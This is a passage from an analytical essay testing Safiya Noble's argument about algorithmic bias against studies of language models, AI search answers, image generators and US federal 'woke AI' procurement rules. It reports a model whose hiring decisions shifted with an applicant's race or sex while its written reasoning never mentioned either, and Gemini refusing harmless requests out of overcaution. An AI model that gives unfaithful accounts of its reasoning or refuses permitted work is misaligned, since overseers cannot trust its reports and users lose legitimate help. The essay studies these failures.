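| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning removed about two-thirds of the measured bias in GPT and Claude and almost none in Gemini or Llama. The GPT figures come from two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not account for all of that drop. The Claude figures compare one model, Opus 4.1, with and without reasoning, and are good evidence that a model's hidden associations need not determine its answer. Reasoning did not weaken similar associations between words unrelated to social groups. One likely explanation is that some models had been trained to handle stereotypes carefully, and reasoning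 allowed that training to affect their answers.

A user can sometimes get the same correction by asking for it. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own associations when asked a follow-up question. But this doesn't help the people Noble worries about, who don't suspect a problem and so have no reason to ask.

### Invented workers

Designers and researchers now use language models to invent people, for example as imaginary customers for a new product. van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of American workers in 41 occupations, and compared them with official employment figures. The prompt named the job and the country but no race or sex. They requested 10,000 profiles per occupation from each model, except DeepSeek, which supplied 1,000. (They give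 the total as over 1.5 million, though these numbers come to about 1.27 million.)

The models usually gave everyone in a job the same sex. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile the same sex, while GPT-4 did so for 99% of profiles and Gemini for 89%. This distortion is far greater than the one in Google's image results, which missed the true share of women by a few percentage points on average. The pattern resembles the low-temperature example, but van der Linden and colleagues used the default settings, so temperature is unlikely to be the whole cause.

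The models did not always favour the stereotypical sex. In 27 of the 164 combinations of job and model, the profiles had the opposite majority from the real workforce, and in 20 of those 27 a mostly male job became mostly female. Women are 23% of American chefs, but all four models made most chefs women. Gemini made 78% of engineers women, against 15% in reality. The researchers' pooled estimate, that women were under-represented by 6 percentage points in a typical job, is a poor guide because women were over-represented in three of the four models when each was analysed separately.

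The results for race were more troubling. On average, the share of white workers in the profiles was 31 percentage points lower than in the workforce, and the share of Black workers was 9 points lower. The Hispanic share was 17 points higher and the Asian share 12 points higher. Gemini made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic. Black workers were nearly absent from many occupations, and in GPT-4's profiles they appeared mainly in a few jobs such as security guard and bus driver.

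Part of the shortage of white workers arises because the official figures count Hispanic people under their race as well. A white Hispanic cook is counted as both white and Hispanic, while the models gave fewer than 1% of profiles more than one label. This double counting can't explain much of the shortage of Black workers, most of whom are not Hispanic.

That shortage is the study's best support for Noble, because a user who requested one profile would have no reason to notice it. The pay figures fit her argument less well. Official figures showed men earning a median of $7,592 more than women across the jobs that could be compared, while three of the four models typically gave both the same salary. The models therefore showed more equal pay than exists in society, although they were less accurate about who does the work.

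### Hiring tests that point the other way

The best evidence against a simple version of Noble's argument comes from hiring. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of applicants for real American job advertisements. The applicants in each pair were identical except for their names, one typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a telephone interview.

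GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. Economists found a slightly smaller gap in the same direction, 1.6 points, when they sent applications to 108 large American companies.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

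Gao and colleagues suggest that tuning first pushed models past neutrality and then brought them back towards it. They didn't test this explanation, and their trend starts with a single model from 2023. The newest models in their panel are from April 2026, and most of the other experiments used older ones, so these results don't establish how the strongest models behave at the end of 2026.

Other researchers found bias in the same direction. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a study by David Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models preferred women across 70 professions. It also reports that in a separate test, JobFair, seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. These results make it unlikely that Gao and colleagues' finding depends on one set of résumés.

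Small changes to the task can widen or narrow the gap. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed that instructions against discrimination brought gaps close to zero in simple tests. They then added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points. The gap remained when the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity. It disappeared when models had to give reasons first, but returned when they could accept only the top 10% of applicants.

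Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the applicant's apparent race or sex, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. Models also favoured applicants who belonged to an alumni group from a historically Black college, so removing names would not have made the process blind to race.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, yet most of them recommended paying her less. The pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar across all industries, and the models date from the GPT-4 era or earlier. Guilbeault and colleagues found that older men scored highest in the ChatGPT résumés they studied, so a model's preferences can also vary with age.

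### Does a reversed bias refute the argument?

For this task, the hiring results refute Noble's prediction that automated systems will routinely disadvantage women and Black people. They support her view that such systems are not neutral, because the same applicants got different answers from different companies' models, and nothing in a one-word answer revealed the preference. A white man who loses an interview because of his name has suffered an allocative harm, which would be bias under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition just as it would be for a Black woman.

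Noble's defenders could reply that names on résumés are the first thing a developer would check. Economists have used that test on employers for decades, and a bad result would make headlines. Dialect gets less attention, and the old prejudice has survived there. On this view, companies have fixed the biases that people test for but not the others.

That is plausible, but if a preference for white applicants, a preference for Black applicants and no preference at each count as evidence for algorithmic oppression, no result could count against the argument. A testable version would predict that bias against less powerful groups persists mainly where few people look for it. The dialect studies fit that prediction, but the favourable treatment of Nigerian Standard English does not, since very few people had tested models on it.

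A direct test would combine the two methods. Researchers could give the same résumé a Black or a white name and attach a personal statement in African American English or standard English. If African American English hurt applicants' chances more than a Black name helped them, the hiring results would be misleading about how well many Black applicants fare.

### Trust, profit and control

Noble's second premise is that people take a high rank as a sign of truth. Language models don't rank results, but people may trust them more because they give a single answer in a confident tone. In 2011 a reader could at least see that the top site for "black girls" was pornographic. A model that answers from its training alone shows no source, so a reader can't tell whether a description came from a scholar or a bigot. None of the experiments on dialect, associations, personas or hiring measured whether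 people believed the output. Given the studies of image search, some people probably would, especially about jobs they know little about.

Her premise about profit has the least support. The strongest evidence against it comes from the persona study, in which models from companies in the United States, China and France showed similar racial distortions. Those companies have different owners and markets but draw on much of the same web text, so the text is a more likely cause than any one company's interests. Profit may still affect which faults a company repairs. A developer loses customers when its chatbot insults people, but far fewer when it slightly prefers standard English. Neglect of this kind could also explain Google's handling of the search "black girls", but outsiders can't test that explanation in either case.

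A model's developer is more clearly responsible for its output than Google was for its search results, because Google could point out that other people wrote the pages it ranked. The developer has no separate author to blame for a sentence the model composed, and it chose the training text, the raters and the rules. The persona study gives some idea of how much those choices can matter. The workers Gemini generated were spread across racial groups about as widely as the real workforce, while the other three models concentrated on one group in most jobs. Van der Linden and colleagues attribute Gemini's wider spread to Google's efforts to increase diversity, although they could not inspect the model's tuning.

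Noble also argued that Black women and girls cannot change what Google shows. With a language model, they can change their own results by asking for a Black engineer or for an answer in their own dialect, but not what everyone else gets by default. Job applicants have even less control over an employer's instructions to a hiring model, because they never see those instructions.

Noble's method is harder to use on language models. A single chatbot answer is weaker evidence than her saved page of search results, because the same prompt may produce a different answer a minute later, and a slight change of wording may affect the answer more than the subject does. Researchers therefore need thousands of answers to establish a pattern.

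Researchers who study language models have one advantage over Google's critics, who could see only the search results. Abdullah and Orji could read the exact probabilities that their ten downloadable models gave each word. Models that run on a company's own computers are less open, and the company can withdraw them. Van der Linden and colleagues wanted to know whether different wording would have changed their results, but the providers had already withdrawn some of the versions they tested.

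## What changes when the search engine writes the answer itself?

When a search engine writes the answer itself, the reader gets one account instead of a list of competing pages. The language model that writes it may leave out a degrading page that ranks first, or repeat its contents under the search company's name. Google launched AI Overviews, its AI search answers, in 2024. They now appear at the top of most American searches, according to *Google Search: AI Overview & AI Mode*, a safety assessment by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media.

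### How an AI search answer is made

Companies keep many details private, but the process usually has five steps. Suppose someone asks "why are black women so angry", which resembles the search suggestions Noble saved in 2013.

First, the software rewrites the question as one or more searches. A search for "Angry Black woman stereotype history" would lead to scholarship about the Sapphire figure, while one for "anger levels by race" would be based on the questioner's premise. Google also helps people write the question. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, said in a talk broadcast in WNYC's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* that the new suggestions offer "nuances that you might not have even thought to add".

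Next, the software retrieves pages, usually from an ordinary search index, so links, clicks and data voids can all bias what it finds. If it ran six independent searches, each with a one-in-ten chance of returning a hate site, the chance of getting at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. But the site would then be one source among many, and the model could answer without using it.

The software then selects the passages that best fit the question. This can favour a page that directly answers a bad question over one that explains what is wrong with the question.

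In the fourth step, the model composes the answer from those passages and from what it learned in training. Stereotypes from that training can enter the answer even if every page is sound. The model's tuning can also offset a bad ranking by leading it to reject the question's premise.

Last, the software adds links to its sources, but those sources don't always support the text. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that such tools sometimes made up links.

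Google often shows an AI Overview even when it cannot match specific pages to a query, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*. Sometimes the answer only suggests that the user made a typo. If it says more than that, the model has to rely mostly on its training.

Some evidence suggests that models can correct for bad search results. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries above search results fared worse, so good results from a chatbot don't guarantee good results in the short answer that most searchers see.

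### The national IQ figures

In 2024 Patrik Hermansson, a researcher at the British anti-racism group Hope Not Hate, was investigating the revival of "race science", which ranks races by supposed inborn ability. When he searched Google for the average IQ of various countries, its AI Overviews gave him figures derived from the psychologist Richard Lynn's work. Wired confirmed this and found that Microsoft's Copilot and the AI search engine Perplexity also drew on Lynn, according to People of Color in Tech's *Google, Microsoft, Perplexity AI Search Results Promote Debunked Racist Research* (2024).

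Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen first published their table of national IQs in 2002. Critics object to how they gathered the data, including their use of dubious samples. Rebecca Sear, a psychology professor at Brunel University of London, is campaigning against the database and calls it worthless in Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of 'fundamentally flawed' database*. White supremacists use the figures to argue for a racial hierarchy.

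Google and Microsoft replied that the web may have little good material on such specific queries, and that their answers link to sources so readers can look further. In a statement quoted in Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of 'Race Science'*, Google described those links as the purpose of AI Overviews.

The first part of this reply is fair. People who think there is no sound figure for a country's IQ won't publish one, so a search for a number mostly finds people who believe in the numbers. But because Google's system writes its own text, it could have stated that no reliable figure exists, which a list of links cannot do, and it displayed the number instead.

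Preferring academic sources would not have solved the problem. The article *Blessed are the Nations with High Levels of Schizophrenia* calls a later version of Lynn's data "the best source of national IQ estimates". Corrections have been slow. In December 2023 the journal Heliyon attached an editorial note to a paper by Gaygısız and Lajunen, accepting that the paper's use of Lynn and Vanhanen's data was "no longer considered valid". Sear's campaign had led to two retractions by the time Retraction Watch interviewed her. The geneticist Adam Rutherford blamed both the AI systems and the scientists who cite Lynn uncritically.

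The closest recent test used a different piece of race science. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina asked models to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of a claim that ethnic groups have shared genetic interests which migration erodes. They queried each model through its website and its API, the connection programmers use. The table gives average scores for some of the models they tested in February 2026.

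| Model | Score through the API | Score on the website |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15 | 36 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75 | 5.5 |

Most models gave the claim little credit, and all scored well-established and clearly refuted statements about evolution correctly. Grok's low score on the website is misleading because it averages thirteen zeros with a 40 and a 42. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to give a score on its website in all 15 attempts, saying a number would make the claim look scientific, but the next versions gave one.

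These results suggest that most models would now express scepticism about Lynn's data if asked to judge it. But a person who types a country's name and "IQ" is asking for a figure. The study didn't test that query or Google's AI Overviews, and it found differences between website and API results, so it is risky to infer one product's answers from another's.

### "I'm alone with an African"

In August 2026 people noticed that AI Overviews gave very different advice depending on who searchers said they were alone with. Tangermann and Christian searched for "I'm alone with an African" and described the result in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (2026). The answer advised them to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe, while the answer for a Briton suggested making a cup of tea.

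Google agreed that the results were wrong. It said the word "alone" had set off a safety flag, according to *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026) in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. This is partly convincing, because a search about being alone with someone from Virginia Beach produced the same warning. But it doesn't explain why the query about a Briton produced an answer about tea. The pattern was also inconsistent, since the query about a Haitian produced a reminder that nationality makes no difference.

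Bhaskar Mitra, who researches search systems, got a hostile answer from Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" but not for the same query with "christian" or "hindu". Other people reported harmful answers about other religions. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query* (2026), Mitra suggests that the answers depended on place, time and user, and perhaps on the software's random choice among likely wordings. So if Google's defenders repeat the search once and get a different answer, they haven't refuted someone who saved a hostile one.

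The French technology site Next tried similar prompts on the Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude chatbots. *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that all three responded more favourably about Western nationalities than about several African ones, and treated Roma people as dangerous. This suggests that the cause is more likely to be the models, or the text they were trained on, than Google's ranking.

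In another case, in July 2026, users compared Google's AI answers to "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" and the same question about a Black doctor. Katie Miller, a political adviser who had worked for the American vice president, called the difference "peak woke". Google blamed particular web pages that the search was picking up and said Gemini itself didn't answer that way. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) pointed out that Google was also claiming copyright in its AI answers.

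Google may not be able to avoid legal liability for an AI-written answer by pointing to the pages it retrieved. In June 2026, a German court held the company liable for false AI Overview answers (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

### Who gets recommended

Noble's interview with the salon owner Kandis raised the question of whether small businesses lose customers when people stop relying on word of mouth. AI answers could make this worse, because they often name only about three businesses. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested what kinds of business AI models name.

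In August 2026 they asked models to recommend doctors, hospitals, nursing homes and financial advisory firms in the 100 largest American metropolitan areas. They gave the model GPT-5.6 Terra the same 2,010 prompts with web search off and then on, and looked up every name in official registers.

| Provider | Names found in the register, search off | Names found in the register, search on |
|---|---|---|
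| Doctors | 11% | 64% |
| Nursing homes | 33% | 71% |
| Hospitals | 48% | 53% |
| Advisory firms | 44% | 52% |

Some of the missing names belonged to real providers that were in the suburbs or had changed their names. But without search, the model evidently invented many doctors and their addresses. A second model, which anyone can download, did even worse without search. Only 5 of the 9,081 nursing homes it named matched the register.

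Search helped small advisory firms a great deal. The share of matched recommendations that went to firms with more than 100 employees fell from 55% to 13%, and the number of different firms rose from 266 to 506. Search also reduced the advantage of big cities. Without it, 16% of recommended doctors matched in the largest third of areas and about 10% in the smallest third, but there was no clear difference when search was on.

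The firms found through search also had cleaner records. With search off, 18.3% of the recommended firms had disclosed misconduct or legal trouble to the regulator, compared with 1.7% with search on and 5.1% of all registered firms. Among firms with more than 100 employees, the rate with search off was only about 1.4 times the normal rate, although Ibrahim and Zaki describe it as 3.6 times "even after adjusting for firm size". They suspect that models memorise firms that get a lot of press, including press about their offences.

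AI answers favoured well-known restaurants, but less strongly than ordinary search on Google Maps did. The typical restaurant in the city inspection records had 357 Google reviews. Restaurants the model recommended with search on had 2.9 times as many, though their ratings were only about a tenth of a star higher. Those that Google Maps displayed had 4.8 times as many.

This is moderately good news for small businesses, provided the model searches. A salon with few reviews would probably still struggle, and if the answer names three other salons, a customer can't scroll down to find it. The study didn't record the owners' race, so it cannot show whether Black-owned businesses gain or lose. Ibrahim and Zaki cite an earlier audit in which the real orthopaedic surgeons that ChatGPT recommended were disproportionately white and male. The field itself is mostly white and male, so the skew alone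 doesn't prove the chatbot added to the imbalance.

Running the prompts cost $20 without search and $163 with it. A company that pays for its own searches therefore has a financial reason to let the model answer without searching, even though search gave users better recommendations. This is a clearer conflict between profit and quality than any Noble identified in the "black girls" results, although the study doesn't show that any company has limited searches to save money.

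### One answer and its sources

Google and Microsoft's defence in the IQ case depended on readers following the links, but few do. In *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults for a month. When a results page had an AI summary, they clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits and on an ordinary result in 8%. Without a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% without one.

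The summaries may not have caused all of this difference. Google showed them for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who asks a question may be satisfied with a sentence, unlike someone who types a shop's name to get to its site. Pew also reran the searches in April to see which produced summaries, so some people may have seen a different page in March. The finding that hardly anyone opens the cited sources doesn't depend on the comparison.

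A reader who stays on the page has little help in judging the answer. Common Sense Media ran more than 2,600 searches from accounts set up for children. Google's AI features gave right and wrong answers with similar confidence and treated forum posts and medical institutions as comparable sources, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026).

A single answer may therefore look more neutral than a ranking, because it hides the disagreement between sources. Ibrahim and Zaki cite early evidence that people scrutinise conversational answers less than search results. However, people don't trust AI answers blindly. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, reported in EMARKETER's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries*, 55% rated AI Overviews on health as somewhat reliable and only 8% as very reliable. Schwartz's *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI* (2026)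 also quotes Reid as saying that users want "AI and the web" rather than AI alone.

None of these findings shows whether people think AI answers are free of racial or political bias. To find out, researchers could give one group a list of links and another group a written answer based on the same pages, then ask both groups how fair the information seemed.

### Advertising in the answers

Advertising has already reached AI answers. Google began placing labelled ads in AI Overviews in October 2024. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and promised that they would not influence the answers. There is no public evidence that either company sells the wording of an answer, a practice that would be much harder for a reader to spot than a sponsored link.

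Businesses can influence the answer without buying an advertisement. When GPT-5.6 Terra recommended doctors, it relied on the marketing pages of health systems and on appointment-booking sites. Only 0.3% of its citations were to government sites, compared with 36% when it recommended nursing homes. Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian research centre, simulated searches about conspiracy theories and found that AI Overviews tended to feature more commercial results. One cited an Amazon page selling a book by a prominent conspiracy theorist.

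Marketers now write pages so that AI systems will cite them, a practice called "generative engine optimisation". Ibrahim and Zaki warn that this could undo the benefits they found. In their audit, some sources for nursing homes were already commercial sites that had repackaged the government's ratings.

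## Can the bias be corrected without taking a side?

Any correction requires judgment, because whoever makes it has to decide what people should see instead. Some of these judgments are easy to defend. Hardly anyone would argue for putting pornography back at the top of the results for "black girls". Reasonable people disagree about others, such as how many Black lawyers a set of pictures should show when few lawyers are Black.

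A company can block a single bad output or change its cause. Changing the cause should also improve outputs that nobody has complained about yet.

### What Google changed

When pornography stopped dominating the results for "black girls" in 2012, Noble wrote on her website that Google had changed its algorithm, and thanked the company. Google made no official statement, according to The Markup, so outsiders can't tell whether its engineers changed the results for one phrase or many.

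Later searches suggest that the change was narrow. In about 2013, Noble reported in The Root that the top result for "black girls" was now a non-pornographic site that played on stereotypes of Black women. Results for Asian and Latina girls had not improved as much. In 2019 the actress Natalie Morales searched for "Latina teen" and found only pornography, according to Reuters' *Google cuts racy results by 30% for searches like 'Latina teenager'* (2022). In July 2019, Google adjusted its ranking for "lesbian" and some other queries. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Algorithm Tweaked To Show Less Porn* quotes the company as saying that it promotes a non-pornographic meaning when there is a reason to read the word that way.

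Another change addressed the cause more directly. In 2022 Google acknowledged that publishers sometimes label explicit material with innocent words, and that the most common matches for a query may not be what the searcher wants. It had started using its language model BERT to judge whether a searcher was looking for explicit content. This inconveniences users little, since anyone who wants pornography can add a word to the query.

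Google said the change had cut "unexpected shocking results" by 30% in a year, and had worked especially well for searches about ethnicity, sexual orientation and gender. But it gave no starting figure, so nobody outside the company knows how many such results remained. Nor did it report how often the model wrongly hid explicit pages from people looking for them, or mistook sex education for pornography. In 2024, searches for "Thai girls" still brought up sexualised results.

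### The missing gorillas

Google Photos is the best-known case of blocking a symptom. In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that the app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the software from applying that label to anything.

Three years later, a Wired reporter loaded 40,000 images into the app and described the results in *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018). The app easily found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it had blocked all four words. Searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" still worked, but they had stopped working by the time of The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), apparently because Google had extended the block even as the technology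 improved.

Two former Google employees told The New York Times that the company had trained the software on too few photographs of Black people and had asked too few employees to try it before launch. Blocking a label fixes neither problem. Google said it had since diversified its training images, but users could not judge the result while the label was switched off. Google's Nest security camera also mistook some Black people for animals during internal tests, and the company fixed the fault before release. In 2020, Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand a "gun", according to AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*.

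Margaret Mitchell, who worked on the problem at Google, defended removing the label "at least for a while". People rarely need to search for gorillas, and a single mistake can do a lot of harm. The size of Google Photos, which had 500 million users in 2018, strengthens her argument. If each user had 1,000 pictures of people, and the software made this mistake once in a billion pictures, it would still make the mistake 500 times.

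That justifies the block as a stopgap, but after eight years it looks more like a way to avoid finding out whether the repair had worked. Other blocks can inconvenience users much more. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Google Photos was refusing to search users' own pictures for "weed" or "cannabis", even where the drug is legal. Google's block on racial terms in Keyword Planner removed any useful suggestions along with the pornographic ones.

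### Choosing a target

A developer can remove an insult without deciding exactly what should replace it, but correcting a group's underrepresentation requires a target number.

Suppose someone asks an image generator for 100 portraits of American lawyers, and it draws 90 white people, 2 Black, 4 Asian and 4 Hispanic. Its developer could aim to match the profession as it is today, to show the four groups equally, or to show an ideal, such as a profession whose racial makeup matches the country's. About 5% of American lawyers are Black. The other figures in the table are rounded or invented.

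| Portraits | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic | Distance from today's profession | Distance from equal shares | Distance from the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 90 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Match today's profession | 80 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Equal shares | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Match the country | 60 | 13 | 7 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0 |

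Statisticians call this the total variation distance. To calculate it, they add up the gaps for all the groups, ignoring minus signs, and halve the total. A distance of 0.10 means that 10 of the 100 portraits would have to show someone from a different group.

Measured against today's profession, the portraits that match the country have an error of 0.20, compared with 0.10 for the uncorrected ones. A developer who switched to the portraits that match the country could truthfully report having removed the whole error if the target is the country, or having doubled it if the target is today's profession.

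Each target has a reasonable defence. Matching today's profession is accurate, but it also repeats the results of past exclusion. Equal shares avoid disputes over employment figures, but they would show Black lawyers at five times their actual share of the profession. They also depend on how the developer divides people up, since adding Native Americans as a fifth group would cut every share to 20%. An ideal may encourage children to enter a career, but somebody has to choose the ideal. Leaving the generator alone is also a choice, because users then get 90 white lawyers in every 100.

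Equal treatment can also mean making one group look worse. After Kabir Ali's video about the search results for "three black teenagers" spread in 2016, Google called the results an anomaly. Noble writes in Time that a later search for white teenagers included a new picture of one as a criminal, while the pictures of Black teenagers had become more wholesome. The publicity alone may have caused these changes. But if Google's engineers added the criminal's picture, they made the two sets of results more alike without making the results for white teenagers more accurate.

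### Comparing pictures with the census

In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) measured how far the racial makeup of pictures from three image generators differed from US census figures, and left the choice of target to whoever uses the results. Their prompts described a person by job, place or surname, with 50 of each, and they generated 100 pictures per prompt. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the pictures by race. They could then compare pictures of "a person from Baltimore" with the population of Baltimore, which is a fairer test of local accuracy than comparing them with one national figure.

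The average distance from the census was 0.31 for both Flux Schnell, from a German start-up, and Google's Imagen 4 Fast, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. All three drew too few Black people. Imagen 4 Fast was the worst, with only 172 of about 15,000 pictures classified as Black. It fell short on every prompt where the census share of Black people was above 5%.

Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census but had the widest range of skin tones, so a school that wanted variety might still prefer it. In all three models, pictures classified as Black resembled one another more than pictures of other groups did. Counting people does not reveal this fault, so a generator could meet any target in the table and still draw much the same Black face each time.

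Some of the racial labels are not very reliable. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini and the human checkers scored about 0.7 overall but only 0.46 on who looked Hispanic. Mucher and colleagues also tested cheap, fast versions of the models and chose prompts to cover each racial group, so the averages don't describe what a typical user sees.

The researchers open with an imagined schoolgirl who asks for a picture of a lawyer six times and gets a white man every time. Accurate pictures would do little for her. If exactly 5% showed Black lawyers, six requests would produce none about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). At 13%, the Black share of the country's population, it would still happen 43% of the time. The researchers also warn that accurate pictures can reinforce stereotypes, and they don't recommend matching the census.

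### Gemini's false history

Google's most public attempt to show more kinds of people went wrong in February 2024, three weeks after its Gemini chatbot began making pictures of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over Black Nazi soldiers, Black Vikings and the chatbot's apparent refusal to draw white people. Google stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people, a heavy loss for users who had wanted nothing controversial, and began restoring the feature to paying customers that August.

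Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google's users live all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players probably wants to see a range of people. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range, but had failed to allow for "cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Raghavan said Google had never meant it to refuse to draw any particular group.

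The mistake was to apply one target to requests that needed different ones. A request for "a lawyer" leaves race open, so a developer has to choose. A request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" specifies it, and one for "German soldiers in 1943" has a historical answer. A rule that ignores these differences will misrepresent history, whether its makers favour diversity or sameness.

The episode is the best evidence for critics of such tuning, because Google had built a social aim into the product without telling users. It also supports Noble's view that people's choices determine what a machine shows, although these choices pushed the results in the opposite direction from the ones she describes. The problem Google was trying to avoid, too few Black people in generated images, is real, as a later test of its Imagen 4 Fast model showed. That test doesn't establish how the Gemini app behaves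 now, since Google tunes the app separately from the underlying image model.

### The order against "woke AI"

The pictures helped bring about a federal order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. The order (Federal Register, 2025) cites a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings because its developers had put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. This partly matches Google's account. Google's tuning did cause the errors, but Raghavan described an oversight, not a decision to sacrifice accuracy.

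The order covers language models that federal agencies buy. The models must answer factual questions truthfully, indicate uncertainty, and be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

There is a good case for this. A government may decide what it wants to buy, and an official who asks a model for a summary of the evidence shouldn't get one with an undisclosed political slant. The order also makes an exception for judgments that users can see, so it is partly a disclosure rule. It allows a model with a point of view as long as nobody presents it as neutral, which is close to what Noble wanted from Google.

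One objection to the order is its wording. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes the order's ban on favouring "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Calling one side's beliefs dogma takes a position on what neutrality means. Another objection is that a company could respond by retuning the model that everyone else uses, because separate versions cost money.

The guidance for carrying out the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), is much drier. It leaves out the reference to DEI, and *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (Axios, 2025) observed that it reads more like the government's rules for high-risk contracts. Agencies must ask sellers for basic documents about a model and a way to report bad answers. They may also ask for the model's standing instructions, the kinds of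 output its filters block and the results of any bias tests. A seller that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the White House budget office extends it.

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) supported the aim but thought the rules too weak to achieve it. Sellers test their own products and handle complaints about them. Agencies have to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although they must change a contract before extending it. Hickok's main example was xAI's model Grok, which had produced text doubting the Holocaust's death toll and promoting claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. The government kept expanding its use of Grok. Hickok is not a neutral observer, since her own organisation had joined a complaint about Grok, but the example is a fair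 test of whether the rule is partisan, as it would be, however carefully worded, if officials enforced it only against views they dislike.

Hickok also wrote that language models have no way to determine whether something is true. That is too strong, because the models in the race-science study all correctly scored well-established and clearly refuted claims about evolution. Models do much worse on questions that people can't agree on either.

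By October 2026, two large federal buyers were using different contract wording. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, issued a contract clause that took effect on 19 October. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the GSA dropped the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and asked for "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity, but kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Harper reported that on 20 October the Pentagon issued contract templates based on the original principles and told its buyers that compliance was mandatory.

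Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the GSA's change with "Hallelujah", which became the title of Will (2026). She said the revisions reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, agreed that the government should test models for bias but didn't know what "ideological content" meant, and a company can't reliably avoid something the buyer hasn't defined.

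### Measuring even-handedness

AI companies have tried to measure neutrality. A common method is to send a model matched requests from opposing political positions, such as one for an essay in favour of stricter voter-identification laws and one for an essay against them. A grader, usually another language model, then compares how fully and willingly the model helped with each. Vought mentions such tests as evidence agencies could request.

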